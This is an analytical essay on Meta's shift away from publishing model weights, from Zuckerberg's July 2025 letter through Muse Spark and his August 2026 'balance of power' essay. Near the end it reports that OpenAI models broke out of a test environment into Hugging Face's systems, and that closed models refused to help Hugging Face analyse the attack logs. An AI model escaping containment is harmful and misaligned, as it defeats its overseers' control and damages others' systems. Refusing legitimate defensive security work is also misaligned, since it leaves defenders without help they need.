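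Zuckerberg presumably meant Meta when he wrote "we." An analyst asked him about Meta's own releases on the afternoon the letter was published, and he referred to the letter in his answer, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* noted that "we" could also mean all of humanity, and Zuckerberg used the word in both senses elsewhere in the letter.

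After the caution, which is the paragraph's only practical remark, he concluded that a free society still "requires that we aim to empower people as much as possible". Earlier in the letter, empowerment came from having a personal assistant, which a company could provide without publishing any weights. The conclusion therefore need not be read as a promise that Meta would lean towards openness whenever it safely could.

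### What the letter leaves out

Outsiders could not use the letter to check whether Meta was being careful. Zuckerberg did not say what test result or dangerous ability would lead Meta to keep a model's weights private. He named no model, so readers could not tell whether he meant Llama 4.1, Behemoth or something the new lab had yet to train. He gave no date apart from the remark about the rest of the decade. He also did not say who would decide, so "we" could have meant Zuckerberg himself, Wang, a committee or an outside body. An outside body would have much less interest than the other three in how Meta's models sold.

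Meta's Frontier AI Framework dealt with some of this. It set out which measured risks would stop the company from releasing a model or its weights. Zuckerberg did not mention it in the letter. He may have thought it too technical for a manifesto, or assumed that it still applied. One line pointing to it would have given readers some idea of what "careful" meant in practice.

### Superintelligence only, or every model on the way to it

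Read literally, the caution is narrow because it concerns only the risks of superintelligence. Zuckerberg again did not define the word in the letter, but on the earnings call he said that Meta meant AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". No such system existed, so by that definition the caution applied to nothing Meta could have published in 2025 and gave developers waiting for the next Llama no reason to worry.

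Zuckerberg probably meant that caution should begin before a system surpasses human beings. On the call he said the new safety concerns came "as you approach real superintelligence". Starting early also makes practical sense, because if Meta waited until a system had surpassed human beings, it might already have published something nearly as dangerous, and it could not take that back.

Zuckerberg also used the word "superintelligence" loosely. The newsletter Transformer doubted that he believed in superintelligence or understood it, because an AI that surpassed people at everything would presumably do more than keep its owner company through a pair of glasses. Max Kesin, who worked on machine learning at Meta, told the newsletter that Zuckerberg was more thoughtful about the subject inside the company. But if "personal superintelligence" mainly meant Meta's next assistant, his caution about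 open-sourcing applied to the models that would run that assistant, which were only months away.

The letter's opening claim about self-improvement makes the boundary even harder to draw. The closest Zuckerberg came to an example on the call was to say that teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4, an open-weight model, to build agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm, though so far only in low volume. If this was one of the glimpses of self-improvement he wrote about, Meta had already published the model behind it. He most likely meant that Meta would become more careful as its models became stronger, and surely not that releasing Llama 4 had been a mistake. He did not say at what point Meta would first keep a model closed for this reason.

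### What was new in the wording

Zuckerberg had already expressed this reservation in April 2024, when he told Patel that Meta would not publish a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. Nolan recalled a podcast remark to the same effect and wrote that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room". The 2024 version was more precise than the letter in one respect, because Zuckerberg said the decision would depend on whether Meta could mitigate the harm.

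Before July 2025, Zuckerberg had voiced such reservations only in interviews. Both of his letters were signed and public, but in the 2024 letter he presented safety as a reason to publish weights, and in the 2025 letter he gave it as a reason to hold back. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared the two letters on the day the second came out and quoted his earlier view that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives".

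Zuckerberg did not withdraw the older argument or explain what was wrong with it. The argument had depended on a balance between well-equipped institutions and bad actors, and perhaps he now thought superintelligence would upset that balance. If so, he had changed his mind about the main safety argument for open models and should have told his readers why. It is just as possible that he still believed the argument for models like Llama and doubted it only for much stronger ones.

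He also sounded more certain that the problem would arise. He had discussed it only as a possibility in 2024, but the 2025 letter, which opened by saying superintelligence was in sight, said that it "will" raise new concerns.

In 2024, Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a positive AI future, but in the July 2025 letter he mentioned it only as something to be careful about. He gave safety as the only reason for care and did not mention any commercial reason to keep a model closed. Yet he had told Patel that Meta would publish a very expensive model only as long as doing so helped Meta, and on the earnings call he brought up competitors as well as safety.

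### How people read it that week

Some journalists were as tentative as the letter. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) warned that the pursuit of superintelligence "could mean" that Meta would play down open source, and Nolan thought the company might be preparing to scale it back. Engadget said Zuckerberg had promised to keep open-sourcing some work, but seemed to be preparing for a future in which Meta's superintelligence "could be a lot less open". These inferences were fair, since the letter's sentence about open source suggested restrictions but didn't announce any.

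Other articles reported a decision that Zuckerberg had not announced. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) first described signs of a "pullback", which is defensible, but later stated as fact that he would keep superintelligence "under proprietary wraps". Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* said that Meta "will no longer release its most advanced AI models to the public" and that its AI had begun refining itself "without human input". Zuckerberg wrote neither in the letter. The other Tom's Guide article had quoted the sentence accurately, so the site's readers could get two quite different ideas of Meta's policy.

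*A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, by M.G. Siegler, goes through the letter line by line. Below the open-source passage, Siegler wrote "Bye bye open source." He then clarified that Llama "may or may not be dead", but that Meta would no longer publish its cutting-edge work. He based this on both the letter's wording and the reported debate over a closed successor to Behemoth, which he thought the letter settled.

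Siegler also distrusted Zuckerberg's stated reason. He found it "weird" that safety mattered now when it had not mattered while most of the industry was objecting to Meta's open releases. He suspected that Zuckerberg wanted to change the subject before the earnings call, after Llama 4 had failed and a series of researchers whom Meta tried to hire had turned it down. The timing does give grounds for the same suspicion that Zuckerberg had voiced about his rivals in January 2024. But he could consistently think that Llama 2 was too weak to do much damage and that a far stronger model might not be, and he had been saying so for over a year.

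Writing in Advisor Perspectives (2025) on 31 July, a columnist took a similar view of the business side, calling the change "a critical pivot" away from Llama. He thought the day's publicity had helped Meta through a transition that might otherwise have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first approach was failing.

Transformer was one of the few to welcome the caution. It dismissed Zuckerberg's pitch as "devoid of both vision and understanding", but saw "at least one glimmer of foresight" in the passage on safety and open source. To anyone who expects superintelligence to be dangerous, withholding its weights is a basic precaution, and the letter was mainly a sign that Zuckerberg had begun to take the danger seriously. Siegler and Transformer could therefore agree about what Meta was likely to do but disagree about whether the letter was good news.

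On the earnings call, Zuckerberg denied that Meta's thinking had "particularly changed", much as the company's spokesperson had in mid-July. He said he expected Meta to keep sharing leading open source models, but not everything it made. Siegler, who had predicted such a denial, was unimpressed. The spokesperson's phrase "mix of open and closed models" committed Meta to very little, because it could describe nineteen open models and one closed one, or one open model and nineteen closed ones.

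### Four readings and what each predicts

The letter and the reactions to it leave four main possibilities for what Meta intended, and each implies something different about Meta's later language models.

| Reading | What Meta would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No change of policy | Release its best language models with open weights, as it had with Llama | A leading model that Meta releases without its weights |
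| Decisions case by case, according to risk | Test each model, and publish the weights of those whose risks it judges acceptable, however strong they are | A model that Meta keeps closed although its own tests found it safe to open, or one that it opens before testing it |
| Strongest models closed, smaller or older ones open | Keep its best model closed at any given time and publish lesser ones | A leading model that comes with open weights at launch, or a lasting end to open releases |
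| Full exit from open weights | Publish no more weights | One new open-weight model |

The claim that Meta's policy had not changed depends on what the policy was. If the policy was to release a mix of open and closed models, as the spokesperson described it, almost nothing Meta did could disprove the claim. The claim can be tested only against Meta's practice through April 2025, which was to publish the weights of every Llama model it released to the public. By that standard, the closed Muse Spark is strong evidence against the claim.

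Deciding case by case is closest to what Zuckerberg wrote, since he gave safety as the only reason for caution. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a list of open and closed models would not show Meta's reasons. Meta would have to publish measurements it had made before the decision. Keeping one model closed without explanation would not refute the claim that Meta decides on safety grounds, but several in a row would make it hard to believe.

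In mid-July, Siegler guessed that Meta would close only its strongest models, giving it much the same strategy as Google and, soon, OpenAI. He thought rivals had probably gained from Meta's openness, since DeepSeek might have distilled Llama into something better. But Meta could follow this pattern of releases because it feared misuse, feared competitors or wanted to sell access, so the pattern would not reveal its motive.

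A policy meant to protect Meta's lead would look much like one based on risk, because a developer's strongest model is usually the one that could do the most harm. The two policies would differ over a very capable model that did well in safety tests, or a small one that was good at designing viruses. They would also differ over when Meta opened a model it had at first kept closed, since a company worried about risk would wait for better safeguards or new test results, while one protecting its lead would wait until it had something stronger to sell.

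None of the commentators quoted here forecast a full exit from open source, though Siegler thought that Llama might be finished. A full exit was the easiest of the four to refute, and the open-weight Muse Glimmer refutes it. A long gap between open releases could not have confirmed it, since Meta might still have been about to publish another model.

The letter's sentence about being careful committed Zuckerberg to almost nothing. Meta could have published every model it trained and said it had checked each one carefully, or published none and said that caution required this. It would have broken its word only by releasing a model carelessly, for instance without testing it, and outsiders would have needed Meta's internal records to prove that. Zuckerberg had been wary of committing himself since at least January 2024, eighteen months before the letter.

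## Did the new lab's first models come with open weights?

In the year after the July 2025 letter, Meta published the weights of several research models, but not those of any of its new general-purpose language models. These were its main releases up to 5 August 2026.

| Date | Model | Purpose | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | DINOv3 | Describing images in a form that other software can use | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
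| 24 September 2025 | Code World Model | Research on how language models write and understand code | Open weights, non-commercial research only |
| 19 November 2025 | SAM 3 | Finding and outlining objects in pictures and video | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Running the Meta AI assistant | Closed, with a private API preview |
| 3 June 2026 | Muse Spark's Contemplating mode | Harder questions in the assistant | Closed, inside Meta AI only |
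| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Coding, and multi-step tasks using other software | Closed, with a public API |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | The same as 1.1 | Closed at release, with a paid API |

### The research models

FAIR, the research lab that the memo had placed inside MSL, had published models for years and continued to do so. Meta released DINOv3 about two weeks after Zuckerberg's letter. DINOv3 turns an image into numbers that describe what each part of it contains, which developers can use to measure forest cover from satellite pictures, for example. Meta trained it on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and its largest version has 7 billion parameters. Another FAIR model, SAM 3, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines everything in a picture or video that matches it. Meta wrote a separate licence for each model. Both allow commercial use but, like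 Llama's, forbid military use.

Code World Model is more relevant to the letter because it is a language model. It has 32 billion parameters and writes computer code. FAIR trained it partly on records of programs running, which show how each line changes the program's variables, so that it would learn what code does as well as what it looks like. Meta published the weights from several stages of training, so researchers can study what each stage adds. But the licence allows only non-commercial research, similar to Meta's terms for the first LLaMA in February 2023. A start-up could not build a product on the model, as it could on Llama 2 and its successors.

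These three releases show that Meta kept publishing weights after the letter, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with its strongest models. DINOv3 and SAM 3 cannot hold a conversation, and Code World Model is less than a tenth the size of the largest Llama Meta had published. Zuckerberg could have let FAIR publish all three whether he was worried about superintelligence or about competitors.

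### The reports about Avocado

Meanwhile TBD Lab, the group Zuckerberg had set up to build Llama's successor, was training a large language model code-named Avocado. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (10 December 2025) cited people familiar with the plans, who said that Avocado would probably appear in the spring and that Meta might launch it as a closed model and sell access to it. Zuckerberg had become involved in the work day to day and was steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use.

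CNBC had reported much the same. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* summarised both accounts, noted that each said only that the model "could" be proprietary, and added that Wang apparently favoured closed models. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* was more definite than its sources, saying that Meta was expected to launch Avocado as a closed model. It also cited Bloomberg's reporting that support for open models had weakened inside Meta after Llama 4's disappointing performance, and that the team was training Avocado with the help of several outside models, including Google's.

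The December reports were better evidence of a change than the New York Times report in July, when a few members of the new lab had only discussed a closed successor to Behemoth. By December there was a specific model, an approximate date, and a way for Meta to earn money from the model. Zuckerberg could still change his mind, as the reports acknowledged.

Avocado was then delayed. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* cites a March 2026 New York Times report that Meta had planned to release the model that month, but that it did worse than models from Google and others at coding, reasoning and writing. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, gave the new date as May or June. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini for Meta's products but had not made a decision.

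Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, ahead of that revised date. Meta did not mention Avocado in either of its two posts about the launch. Muse Spark came from the same lab in the season that Bloomberg's sources had predicted, so Avocado may have been its working name. But Meta described Muse Spark as small and said it had larger models in development, so Avocado could instead have been one of those.

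### What Muse Spark was, and how good

Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, the kind that the eleven recruits named in the memo had mostly worked on elsewhere. It accepts text, images and speech, answers in text, and can take in up to 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly two novels. At launch, users could choose between an instant mode and a thinking mode. A third mode, Contemplating, which Meta began rolling out later, runs several copies of the model on a question in parallel and combines their answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June.

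Meta called the model "small and fast by design" and a foundation for larger ones in its announcement for the general public, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In a technical post with the same title and year, Meta claims that the lab's new methods reach the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta also worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data to improve the model's answers about health.

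Meta's own benchmark results put Muse Spark close to the best models of the time but mostly behind them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, against 92.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark came first on a difficult health benchmark, with 42.8%. After the dispute over Llama 4's scores, Kahn made his verdict conditional on independent tests.

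Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, gave Muse Spark 52 on its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *Life After Llama*. The gap was wider in coding, where Muse Spark scored 47 and GPT-5.4 scored 57. But Muse Spark used fewer tokens to complete the index, about 59 million compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and about 158 million for Opus 4.6. These results broadly agree with Meta's, so this time the company does not seem to have overstated its model's performance.

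Muse Spark was therefore near the frontier but did not lead it. By the account Zuckerberg gave Patel in 2025, only the unreleased Behemoth had come as close before, so Muse Spark was the first model of its class that Meta released, and the company withheld its weights.

### Where people could use it, and what Meta withheld

Willison (2026), in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, found that anyone with a Facebook or Instagram login could use Muse Spark on the meta.ai website on launch day. The model also ran the Meta AI app. By 12 May Meta had started adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and gradually to its glasses in the United States and Canada. All of this was free for users. Within a few months Meta could offer the model to billions of people, which is what Zuckerberg had meant by distribution in the July 2025 letter.

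Developers got much less, because Meta offered API access only as a "private preview" for selected partners. Kahn observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the closed models of Meta's rivals, which sell access to almost anyone. *Life After Llama* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods among the things Meta did not disclose about the model. For Llama 4, Meta had disclosed the parameter counts even for Behemoth.

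Meta described Muse Spark as "purpose-built for Meta's products". It can use public posts from Instagram, Facebook and Threads when someone asks about a place or a trend, and its shopping mode suggests things to buy, using ideas from creators the user may already follow. That description suggests the model had become part of the product, and Zuckerberg had told Patel he would reconsider publishing weights in that case.

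### Hopes and plans for open versions

Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to offer versions of its new models "eventually" under an open source licence, but its sources said Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. Axios also reported that Wang thought Meta could make the latest AI widely available and give developers an American-made open option, while OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on governments and businesses. But he had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios thought Meta was hedging, and noted that Alibaba, also known for publishing weights, had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models to itself.

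This was only a plan, reported by unnamed sources without a date. "Versions" could mean the same model with a few parts removed or a much smaller related model, and the two would differ greatly in usefulness to a developer.

Meta's own statement on 8 April was weaker. At the end of a paragraph about access, the company wrote that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". This wording did not commit Meta to releasing any weights, and it excluded the model the company had just released. Meta did not mention open-sourcing in its technical post, whose readers were the most likely to want the weights.

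Zuckerberg went a little further in a Threads post, saying that the Muse family would in future include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). This is best read as a plan rather than a wish, since he said what Meta would do. But he gave no date, size or licence, so Meta could have fulfilled the plan by publishing one small model years later.

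Nobody at Meta promised to release the Muse weights, so if the company had published none by the end of 2026, developers could have complained that they were disappointed but not that it had broken a commitment. They could at least tell from the July 2024 letter which way Meta's policy leaned. In April 2026 they had to infer it from a stated hope, a sentence on Threads and two conditions from anonymous sources.

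According to Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, Wang later told Bloomberg that Meta's old approach to open source no longer suited its most advanced models. He said the company had kept Muse Spark proprietary after warnings early in training of raised risks, including biological ones. This fits with the technical post, in which Meta judged the finished model's risks acceptable "given its deployment context", meaning on Meta's own servers with its safeguards in place. A model can be safe enough to offer in an app but still too risky to let people download and alter. However, Bloomberg's sources in December had connected a closed Avocado with selling access, so safety may have been only part of the reason.

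### Versions 1.1 and 1.2, and the paid API

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, and developers no longer needed an invitation to use it. It was the first Spark model with a public API (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). Meta claimed large improvements in how well the model operated a computer and used other software. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also said the model beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning, but did not compare it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still ahead on at least one coding leaderboard.

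Zuckerberg said the aim was "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". In his 2024 letter, he had described low cost as an advantage of running open models on one's own machines, but now he was offering developers low prices for models running on Meta's machines.

Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 if the customer let it use the data "to improve our products", according to Willison (2026). Willison compared the standard price to that of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cost $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. In September, Meta was charging the same standard and discounted prices for the next version, according to its developer page *Muse Spark 1.3*.

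Under Llama's arrangement, Meta could not see what people typed, but customers of Muse Spark 1.2 had to send their data to Meta's servers. Meta could use the data of customers who chose the cheaper version, and it valued that data enough to give up more than 90% of the price. Customers who paid full price kept their data out of Meta's product development.

The API also affected a premise of the 2024 letter, that Meta did not depend on income from selling access to its models. That was still true in August 2026, but Meta had started to sell access. It soon added an image generator to the same service at a cent per picture.

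Muse Spark 1.2 was not the best model on the market, even by Meta's figures. The developer page for its successor shows it behind Anthropic's Opus 5 on all nine benchmarks where the two are compared. It also trails OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ten of eleven, winning only on a test of using professional tools. On a benchmark of long coding tasks, it scored 55, while the other two scored 73 and 74. Meta was competing mainly on price, and charging even a low price would have been harder if any cloud company could download the model and serve it for less.

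### How developers reacted

Many developers saw the closed launch as a loss. *Life After Llama* noted the worries of people who had built on Llama, and called Meta's turn away from leading the American open-weight field "a significant loss for the developer community". Addy Osmani, a software engineer, collected reactions on his website. One person recalled that Llama had been the face of open AI for a couple of years and said the scene had changed suddenly. Another called the decision a major mistake that Meta could still fix.

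These developers kept the Llama models they already had, but they could no longer expect a better one. Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site in September 2026. A firm that had fine-tuned Llama 4 in the spring of 2025 could stay with an ageing model, switch to another company's open weights, or wait for API access and depend on a supplier, which Zuckerberg had warned against in 2024.

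Osmani wrote of the decision, "I understand it, and I hope they revisit it." He thought competition, safety and regulation all gave a company reasons to be cautious about publishing a frontier model's weights. Willison simply told his readers in April that Muse Spark was "hosted, not open weights". In July, with a few days' early access to version 1.1, he wrote a plug-in that lets people use it from the command line. For programmers who only want to send questions to a capable and cheap model, it makes little difference who holds the weights.

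Investors didn't seem to mind that the model was closed. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), which described the closed release as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Investors were probably relieved that Meta had a competitive model again.

### Which readings of the letter fitted by 5 August 2026

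By then it was no longer plausible that Meta's policy was unchanged, at least if that policy meant its practice up to April 2025. Meta had released its leading language model three times, counting updates, each time without the weights. The spokesperson's phrase "mix of open and closed models" was still accurate, but Meta was now keeping its most important models closed.

Meta still released some models with open weights. Code World Model was a new open-weight language model, and DINOv3 and SAM 3 were available even for commercial use. These releases might not have satisfied developers waiting for a new Llama, because Meta had not published a general-purpose language model for sixteen months and Code World Model was a non-commercial model for research on code.

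Meta may still have been deciding case by case, according to risk, whether to release weights. Wang's explanation and the safety condition reported by Axios both supported this interpretation. To confirm it, outsiders would have needed to know what Meta had measured early in training and why the result ruled out publishing the weights, and Meta's launch posts did not explain this.

Meta's releases best fit the reading Siegler proposed in July 2025, that Meta would close its strongest models and open lesser ones. FAIR's research models were open, the flagship was closed, and Wang expected some of the largest models to stay closed. But Siegler's reading also implied that Meta would open smaller or older Muse models, which it had not done by 5 August. Muse Spark was small by Meta's own account, and Meta had replaced it twice without publishing the older version's weights. On 10 August, Meta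 launched new open-weight models, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

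## How did Zuckerberg's account of the risks change by August 2026?

On 10 August 2026, the day Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on Meta's website. In 2025 he had treated the dangers of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about publishing weights. He now argued that the greater danger was only a few organisations having superintelligence. The piece was more than ten times as long as the July 2025 letter, and PPC Land counted 6,542 words and 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in it.

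### The dispute over Chinese open models

By then, open weights had become a political issue in Washington. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model.

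The Trump administration had considered measures against Chinese models the year before, such as putting several Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, and Kimi K3 revived those efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Senior officials also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' makers. They backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

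Meta signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Google and OpenAI signed within days but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

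Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to the Times, Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, a narrower aim than banning open weights.

In August the administration settled on a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Its drafters said that nothing in it restricted open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials later considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had still imposed no restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Beijing might limit the supply of Chinese models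 first. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules from October. One of their proposed thresholds is two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds.

In his essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting open models, even foreign ones. He wanted American models to beat them, and asked the government to loosen limits on training data and protect distillation.

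### The argument from a balance of power

Zuckerberg's safety argument has four steps:

1. People's values and interests conflict, so no technology can serve all of them at once.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others, and so could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as long as none of them becomes too powerful.
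4. Safety therefore depends on a balance of power, and the best way to achieve it is to give superintelligence to everyone.

A system can be safe without pleasing everyone. People do disagree about how to live, and one system in charge of the world would have to favor some views over others. But people who disagree about religion or taxes nearly all want to avoid a pandemic and to be able to switch off a machine that misbehaves. Whether developers can build systems that stay within such shared limits is a technical question that disagreement over values does not settle.

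Casey Newton made a similar complaint in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. His main worry was that Zuckerberg treated safety as a matter of who has power, when nobody had yet shown they could reliably control the systems. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Zuckerberg illustrated his argument with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and quicker than it is today. This is plausible, but courts suit his argument better than most of the dangers people associate with AI, because in court the two sides follow the same rules, each can answer the other's arguments, and a judge ends the dispute.

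### Does everyone having the same tool favour the defence?

Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with the only cybersecurity superintelligence could probably break into almost any system. If everybody had one, he argued, people would use them to harden and update every system, making them all more secure than they are now. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but once a defender repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Zuckerberg expected defenders to win permanently once AI could make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

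Until then, an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a hospital has to test a repair and install it on machines it may not be able to turn off. Zuckerberg seems to have recognised this problem. He proposed that labs give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and provide engineers to help it secure critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He also wrote that defenders would have more computing power than attackers and "in some cases" more advanced models.

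In Zuckerberg's account, the defence wins because it has more resources and an earlier start, not because everyone has the same tool. The need for an earlier start would also be a reason to delay a model's release until the repairs are in place. He was reluctant to accept this because he thought a policy that delayed American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead over China. But he acknowledged that when American labs were more than a few months ahead, taking longer "may lead to safer solutions".

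Relying on the better-equipped side also assumes that it is benign, as Zuckerberg had assumed in his 2024 letter. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected in TIME that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to stay in power.

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's side came from an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reported that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself. Zuckerberg cited the episode, though he described it as patching vulnerabilities rather than analysing logs.

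The episode shows that a supplier's safeguards can block a defender when help is most needed. But an attacker using an open model is also free from refusals, so the episode is weak evidence about which side gains more overall. Developers of closed models can also make exceptions for defenders they have vetted, as OpenAI was starting to do with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Platformer. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wanted tests before release to settle the question. For software, Zuckerberg's argument is reasonable over the long run, but much weaker for the months after a powerful new model comes out.

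### Biological risk and the promise to adjust

Zuckerberg was less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He called for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. He thought labs should keep reducing the risks in their models, but he relied mainly on governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

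That promise means less for open models than for closed ones, because Meta cannot recall published weights and could only be more careful with the next model. With a contagious disease, the first harmful example might be an epidemic. Newton objected that Zuckerberg never explained how he would deal with "a harm we can't iterate our way out of".

Amodei had explained two weeks earlier why biology might differ from software. He worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, and he gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccinating a population takes much longer than repairing software, which a company can do on millions of machines overnight.

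Zuckerberg's best reply is that an attacker with a model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to grow a virus, and physical goods may well be easier to control than knowledge. He could add that holding back a model does little good if a foreign rival has already published an equally capable one. The disagreement then depends on whether someone could make a dangerous pathogen from supplies too common to control, and on whether Meta's model would help them more than the open models already available. Researchers can at least partly measure both before a release. The decades without a major attack are weaker evidence, because for most of that time few people had the necessary expertise, which a capable model might supply.

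Zuckerberg did not repeat his 2024 suggestion to leave some knowledge out of the training data, so his main answers were controls on materials and faster cures.

### What changed since the July 2025 letter

| Subject | July 2025 letter | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | "Novel safety concerns", without examples; central control of superintelligence | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses, tyranny and loss of control, all as problems of power |
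| Publishing weights | Meta must be careful about what it opens | Open models prevent harmful centralisation, and restricting them would be a mistake |
| Keeping models back | No danger mentioned | The "most dangerous scenario", if leading labs keep powerful models for themselves |
| AI that improves itself | Slow but undeniable progress | One system might overtake everyone else |
| Foreign competition | No mention | A month's delay could put American leadership at risk |
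| Who judges the risk | "We" | Meta's board is to approve the safety criteria |
| Distribution | Meta's products | Meta's products and "some" open models |

Zuckerberg still disliked central control, but he now treated safety as a reason to distribute the technology itself, much as he had in his 2024 letter. He did not mention the caution he had expressed in between or say why he now gave it less weight. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview published the same morning, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discussed.

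The "most dangerous scenario" Zuckerberg described was leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", so that no other system could check theirs. He made the remark while discussing how humanity could keep control over AI, and he acknowledged in the same sentence that releasing capable models has risks too. The remark was not a condemnation of closed models, because a company that offers its model in a free app or through an API is not keeping it for itself in that sense. Meta could therefore withhold the weights of Muse Spark without creating the scenario. His description better fits a model that only its developer's staff can use, such as OpenAI's Astra at the time. OpenAI had said days earlier that it was slowing Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities.

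His commitment on open weights was also weaker than his argument for them. He wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". This acknowledged a pause and was firmer than the hope Meta had expressed in April, but "some" left Meta free to keep any particular model closed. Axios reported that Meta separately said that day that it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

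Zuckerberg said that Meta could resume because Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running", which suggests that the pause resulted from rebuilding the organisation. Wang had instead attributed the closed release of Muse Spark to warnings of biological and other risks. Both reasons may have contributed. Zuckerberg also wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", whereas in 2024 he had argued that publishing a model gave away little because rivals would soon catch up. If Meta values a two-month lead so highly, it has a reason to keep its newest model closed for at least that long.

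### Access through Meta's products, or the weights themselves

Most of the distribution Zuckerberg described in the essay would happen through Meta's own services. Everyone would get a personal agent, with a free version for billions of people and an auction where users could bid for more computing power. This might give ordinary people good tools, but it is a less convincing way to stop a few companies from holding too much power, because Meta would still decide what the agent can do, how much it costs and who may use it.

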